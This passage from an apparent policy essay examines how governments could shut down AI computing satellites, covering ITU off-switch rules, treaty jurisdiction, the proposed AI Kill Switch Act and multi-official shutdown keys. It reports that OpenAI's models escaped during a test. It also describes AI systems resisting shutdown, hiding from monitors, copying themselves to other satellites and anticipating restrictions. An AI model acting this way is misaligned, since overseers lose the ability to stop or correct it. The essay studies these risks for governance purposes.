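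Countries have been moving away from these weapons, at least in their formal commitments. The United States promised in 2022 not to carry out destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles, and Silverstein counted 35 countries with similar commitments by September 2023. Most of them had no such weapons to test, and China, Russia and India had not joined. The promise covers only tests, so a country could keep it and still build the deterrent Leicht describes. Missile-defence interceptors can already hit satellites, and Silverstein thinks the United States is unwilling to give them up.

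Leicht's argument is stronger for deterrence than for shutdown. The threat of debris might deter a government that fears debris more than it wants a lead in AI, but only if its rivals could tell reckless AI development from ordinary computing. Infrared observation can't distinguish the two. The threat might not deter an AI system that has already escaped human control. Filling its orbit with debris could take years to disable most of the satellites, and the system would need only one working satellite and a link to copy itself elsewhere.

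## Who may order a shutdown

A government that wants a constellation stopped can order the operator to switch it off, which is far cheaper than a missile and leaves no debris. But the order needs a legal basis, and most satellite law is older than the AI industry. The closest existing duty is to fit satellites with an off switch for their radio transmitters.

### The off switch that satellites already have

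The duty comes from the Radio Regulations, a treaty overseen by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for radio frequencies. Rule 22.1, which appears in ITU's *Space services*, requires satellites to have devices "to ensure immediate cessation of their radio emissions by telecommand" whenever the treaty calls for it.

Governments first agreed on such a rule in the 1960s, when solar panels had begun to keep transmitters running for years. Vanguard 1, which the United States launched in 1958, could not receive commands, and its solar-powered transmitter worked until 1964. IARU (2019), the international federation of amateur radio societies, says the rule is in operators' own interest. Operators who suffer interference want the other station switched off quickly, so they should offer the same in return. IARU also advises that the cut-off work independently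 of every other system on board.

The American version, *Cessation of emissions* in the Code of Federal Regulations, is looser. It accepts any device that ensures "definite cessation", such as battery life, timers or commands from the ground. Battery life was a reasonable method for Sputnik 1, but it does little to silence a satellite with solar panels. Amateurs face a stricter rule than companies do, because *Space station*, in the same code, requires amateur satellites to stop transmitting on telecommand whenever the FCC orders it.

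In July 2026 the FCC adopted *Space Modernization for the 21st Century* (2026), a complete rewrite of its satellite licensing rules. It keeps the off-switch duty almost word for word and extends it to ground stations. It also requires licensees to secure satellite commands against unauthorised use, which the voluntary cybersecurity guidance cannot require. The new rules take effect on a date that FCC staff will announce.

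A rule requiring an off switch does not ensure that the switch exists or works. *Cessation of emissions* (2003), a letter from ITU to governments, warned that satellite designers might not be including one systematically. Galaxy 15 presumably met the rule at launch, yet Intelsat could not silence it for almost nine months in 2010.

The ITU also depends on national governments for enforcement. Jakhu's *Dispute resolution under the ITU agreements* describes how illegal transmitters on the ground interfered with SMOS, a €315 million ESA probe that measures soil moisture and ocean salinity. ESA had to go through a "tricky and lengthy process" to get the transmitters shut down, even though officials could have reached them by road.

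For AI satellites, the biggest gap is that the duty covers only radio, not chips or lasers. The Radio Regulations define radio waves as those below 3,000 gigahertz, while the lasers that link satellites typically work at nearly 200,000 gigahertz. Starmind could therefore obey an order to stop all its radio emissions, keep computing, and send the results by laser to Starlink, which would radio them to the ground.

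Ending the operator's licence would not stop the chips either. Under the new rules, an operator that loses its licence must keep control of its satellites until they leave orbit, but nothing requires it to turn off the payload. The FCC acknowledges that some violations may be impossible to remedy after launch. The agency could add a short rule requiring an off switch for computing, but it might first need permission from Congress because its authority comes from a law on communications.

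### Which country is in charge

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 partly settles who may order a shutdown in space. Article VI makes each country responsible for what its companies do in space and requires "authorization and continuing supervision" by the "appropriate" country. Article VIII gives "jurisdiction and control" over a satellite to the country that registers it.

*Orbital data centers and the legal vacuum threatening AI governance*, a JURIST commentary by Vishal Sharma, argues that orbital computers could become "Legal Ghost Ships" beyond any court's reach. Sharma is right that no court can seize one, and that the country in charge has no treaty duty to enforce other countries' privacy laws. But "vacuum" is too strong, because a registered satellite always has a country with jurisdiction over it. Sharma also assigns supervision to the "launching state", which can mean several countries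 at once, including the one that launches the satellite, the one that arranges the launch, and the one whose territory or launch site is used. These countries share liability for damage, but only one of them can register the satellite.

Suppose a Norwegian company operates an AI satellite that Norway has registered. An American rocket launched it from Florida, a company in the United Arab Emirates owns its chips, and an American laboratory developed its model.

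| Country | Whom it can order | What it can demand | What it still lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | The satellite operator | Cut power to the chips or bring the satellite down | A way to act if the operator refuses, unless it holds a key |
| United States | The AI laboratory and the launch company | Withdraw the model and launch no replacements | Authority over the satellite itself |
| United Arab Emirates | The owner of the chips | Stop renting them out | Access to the power switch |

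Norway has the best legal claim, but American officials might be the first to learn that the model was dangerous. If the laboratory had handed over a copy of the model, its decision to withdraw the model might not affect the satellite. The Emirates might want the chips to keep running. The treaty has no procedure for settling such a dispute within hours, so the companies and governments should agree before launch on whose shutdown order everyone will follow.

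If the Norwegian company sold the satellite to a buyer in a country that took no part in the launch, the registration could not simply move to that country, because only a launching state can register a satellite. Norway would keep jurisdiction over the satellite but would no longer regulate its operator.

A shareholder can put pressure on a company but cannot order a shutdown. *In space, everyone can hear you stream* (LaRivee and Petit, 2026) reports that Gulf funds bought an estimated $15 billion to $17 billion of the shares in SpaceX's $85 billion initial public offering. LaRivee and Petit worry about who will influence orbital computers, but concede that investment alone does not bring control.

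Starmind is a simpler case, since an American company plans to build, launch and operate it. But no US agency has a clear duty to supervise computing in orbit, though the FCC licenses radios and the FAA licenses launches. The Commerce Department has proposed certifying missions that existing rules do not clearly cover, and the FCC intends to incorporate those certificates into its licences where it can. An off switch could be a condition of certification, but the scheme would be voluntary.

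Strict rules in one country could also send operators elsewhere. Leicht names Norway, Sweden, Scotland, New Zealand, Canada and Australia as good places to launch into sun-synchronous orbit, and expects some companies to look for favourable terms or a way to escape the American government. He sees some benefit in spreading oversight among more countries, but more governments would then have to cooperate to carry out a shutdown.

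### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

U.S. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) on 23 July 2026. Lieu's office presented it partly as a response to the escape of OpenAI's models that month, but his copy of the text, U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), is dated 13 July, about a week before OpenAI disclosed the incident.

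The bill covers AI systems whose development used computing worth more than $100 million at cloud prices. A company has to comply if it operates such a system, offers it to others, and, together with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security, through its cybersecurity agency, would update these definitions every year.

Companies would have to be able to stop the system from answering requests, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The department would have 90 days to turn these duties into rules. It would also have to consider milder steps, such as slowing the system, disabling one of its capabilities or moving its work to an older version.

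The government could order a shutdown only after a "covered incident". This means that, outside structured testing, an AI system has done at least one of the following:

- interfered with a lawful shutdown instruction;
- hidden its capabilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- behaved in an unintended way that killed at least ten people or did at least $100 million of damage;
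- pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

The exception for testing could cause a dispute that delays the response to an emergency. OpenAI's models were taking a test when they escaped, so a company in the same position might argue that no covered incident had occurred. The government would have a good reply, since the bill defines red-teaming, its main example of such testing, as taking place in a controlled environment.

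An emergency order would work as follows:

1. The Secretary of Homeland Security consults the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, then determines that a covered incident has occurred.
2. The Secretary orders the company to take action in proportion to the incident, up to a full shutdown.
3. As soon as practicable, the company saves the model and its telemetry, warns users, and confirms that it has carried out the order.
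4. The department verifies this through an audit, telemetry, an on-site inspection or another forensic review.
5. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider and 60 days to go to a federal appeals court in Washington. Asking the Secretary does not suspend the order.

A company that disobeyed an emergency order could face a fine of up to $20 million a day. The limit for other violations is $2 million a day.

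### The Act in orbit

The bill does not mention satellites, and its definitions fit some orbital operators badly. SpaceX has merged with the AI developer xAI, as JURIST notes, so it could both run the models and control their power supply. A smaller company that only rents out orbital chips might earn too little to be covered, or argue that it does not operate the AI system. Its customer, the AI developer, would have to be able to shut the system down but might be unable to command the satellites. Regulators could close this gap by requiring developers to rent chips only from operators who have agreed to obey a shutdown order.

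The bill might also fail to cover Leicht's defiant laboratory. If the laboratory kept its most advanced model for its own use, it would not meet one of the conditions for coverage, which is making that model available to a third party. The department could change the definition by rule, but only if it knew that such models existed.

On-site inspection is impossible in orbit, but the bill lets the department choose telemetry instead. It does not require a signed power meter, which would make the telemetry harder to fake.

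The bill's most serious omission is that it doesn't specify how well a shutdown has to work. It requires a "technical capability" but sets neither a success rate nor a deadline in minutes. Suppose an operator ordered all of its 100,000 satellites to stop and 5,000 kept computing. The operator could say that it had the capability and that the failures were bad luck. At the 0.999 reliability required of the strictest rocket destruct systems, only about 100 would still be running.

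The bill also excuses technical defects that a company corrects within 30 days of finding them. This is reasonable for a data centre, where a technician can replace a broken switch. In orbit, operators can fix some defects with software but can't fix others. An operator could also spend most of the 30 days looking for a fix while the affected chips kept running. If the rules are issued after many satellites have been launched, the department might have to accept off commands that depend on software, or tell companies to stop using satellites they can't modify. Making the off switch a condition of launch would be better, but the bill gives the job to a cybersecurity agency that does not approve launches.

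The fines would matter to most companies, because a firm that earns $500 million a year takes in less than $1.4 million a day. But a fleet of 100,000 satellites might cost $350 billion at the price Forethought estimates for cheap launches. A year of maximum fines would be $7.3 billion, or about 2 per cent of that, so a company that believed it was about to build superintelligence might choose to pay them.

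As of early December 2026, the Act was still a bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported on 26 November that Lieu, who had just won a leadership post among House Democrats, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. If Congress does not pass the bill by 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### The case against a central switch

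Political abuse is the most obvious danger. The bill requires companies to be able to suspend any account, user or pattern of use that the Secretary identifies as a risk, even if the risk is only a breach of the company's terms of service. After a covered incident, an emergency order could include these suspensions. An administration could use such an order to cut off a newspaper or an opposition campaign while claiming to contain a dangerous model. The order is supposed to be proportionate, but the Secretary is the first to judge whether it is, decides the first appeal, and can reject that appeal by not answering for five days. The bill sets no expiry date for an order.

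A switch for orbital computers would also concentrate power. Leicht points out that states, counties and cities all have some control over data centres on their land, but only a few federal agencies and launch sites, such as the FCC and SpaceX's Starbase in Texas, would control satellites. Other countries would have even less say. If a hospital in Kenya relied on an American constellation, an official in Washington could turn off its service, and the bill would give the hospital no right of appeal.

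Supporters of the bill answer that officials already have this kind of power and use it without proper rules. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) says the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" to shut down two of Anthropic's most advanced models earlier in the year. That episode is a good argument for writing down who may order a shutdown and on what grounds, but it does not show that the bill's own limits are strict enough.

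Attackers would want the switch too, as Nvidia has argued about off switches in chips. They might not need to steal a key, because faked evidence that a model had escaped might persuade the official who held the switch to shut down the fleet.

A justified shutdown could still hurt people who depend on the system. The bill requires the department to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and the option of moving work to a backup. If a constellation of 100,000 satellites supplied 10 gigawatts of computing, keeping enough capacity on the ground to replace the most important tenth would cost around $40 billion over five years, based on Forethought's estimate of ground costs. Without a backup, officials might hesitate to use the switch.

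### Sharing the switch without losing too much time

The usual answer to abuse and theft is to divide the key among several people, so that no one can act alone. This need not be slow. Suppose each official takes 30 minutes on average to answer a request, with waits that follow an exponential distribution and do not affect one another. If n officials hold keys and k of them must agree, the average wait in minutes is

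30 × [1/n + 1/(n − 1) + … + 1/(n − k + 1)].

| Who must agree | Average wait | Chance of waiting over two hours | Officials needed to abuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One official, with no deputy | 30 minutes | 1.8% | 1 |
| Any one of three | 10 minutes | 0.0006% | 1 |
| Two of three | 25 minutes | 0.1% | 2 |
| Three of five | 24 minutes | 0.006% | 3 |
| All three of three | 55 minutes | 5.4% | 3 |

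Requiring approval from three of five officials is the most attractive arrangement here. It is slightly faster than relying on one official and much harder to abuse. In practice, the advantage would be smaller, because a cyberattack or natural disaster could make several officials unreachable at once. The officials would also need time to discuss the evidence, and a model could copy itself to another satellite well within 24 minutes.

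The order then has to reach someone who can carry it out. The FCC's new rules require every operator to name a collision-avoidance contact who is available around the clock and can make operational decisions. Regulators could require the same for shutdown orders.

Graduated measures limit the harm to customers, but they take time to choose because officials have to work out which accounts or satellites are involved. A capable model could also detect the first mild restriction and prepare for the next. When officials suspect that a model is trying to escape, it is safer to stop everything first and then restore services one group at a time. The bill would allow this if a full shutdown were proportionate to the incident.

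Court review is the slowest safeguard if it comes before the order, so the bill puts it afterwards. American surveillance law is stricter. In an emergency, the Attorney General can approve surveillance of a suspected foreign agent without a warrant but must apply to a court within seven days. A similar rule for shutdowns would make the government justify its order to a court, whereas the bill leaves it to the company to sue.

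The safeguards could also depend on how easily the operator can undo the shutdown. Any one of three officials might be allowed to cut power to the chips for a day with a reversible switch, since misuse would mean losing a day of computing. Three of five officials, including at least one from outside the administration, would have to agree to extend the order, and a court would review it within a week. Blowing a fuse or bringing satellites down would need the court's approval first.

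When a temporary order expires, the chips should stay off until the operator sends a command to restart them. If they restarted automatically, a dangerous system would be running again after a day, even if the officials were cut off or still arguing.
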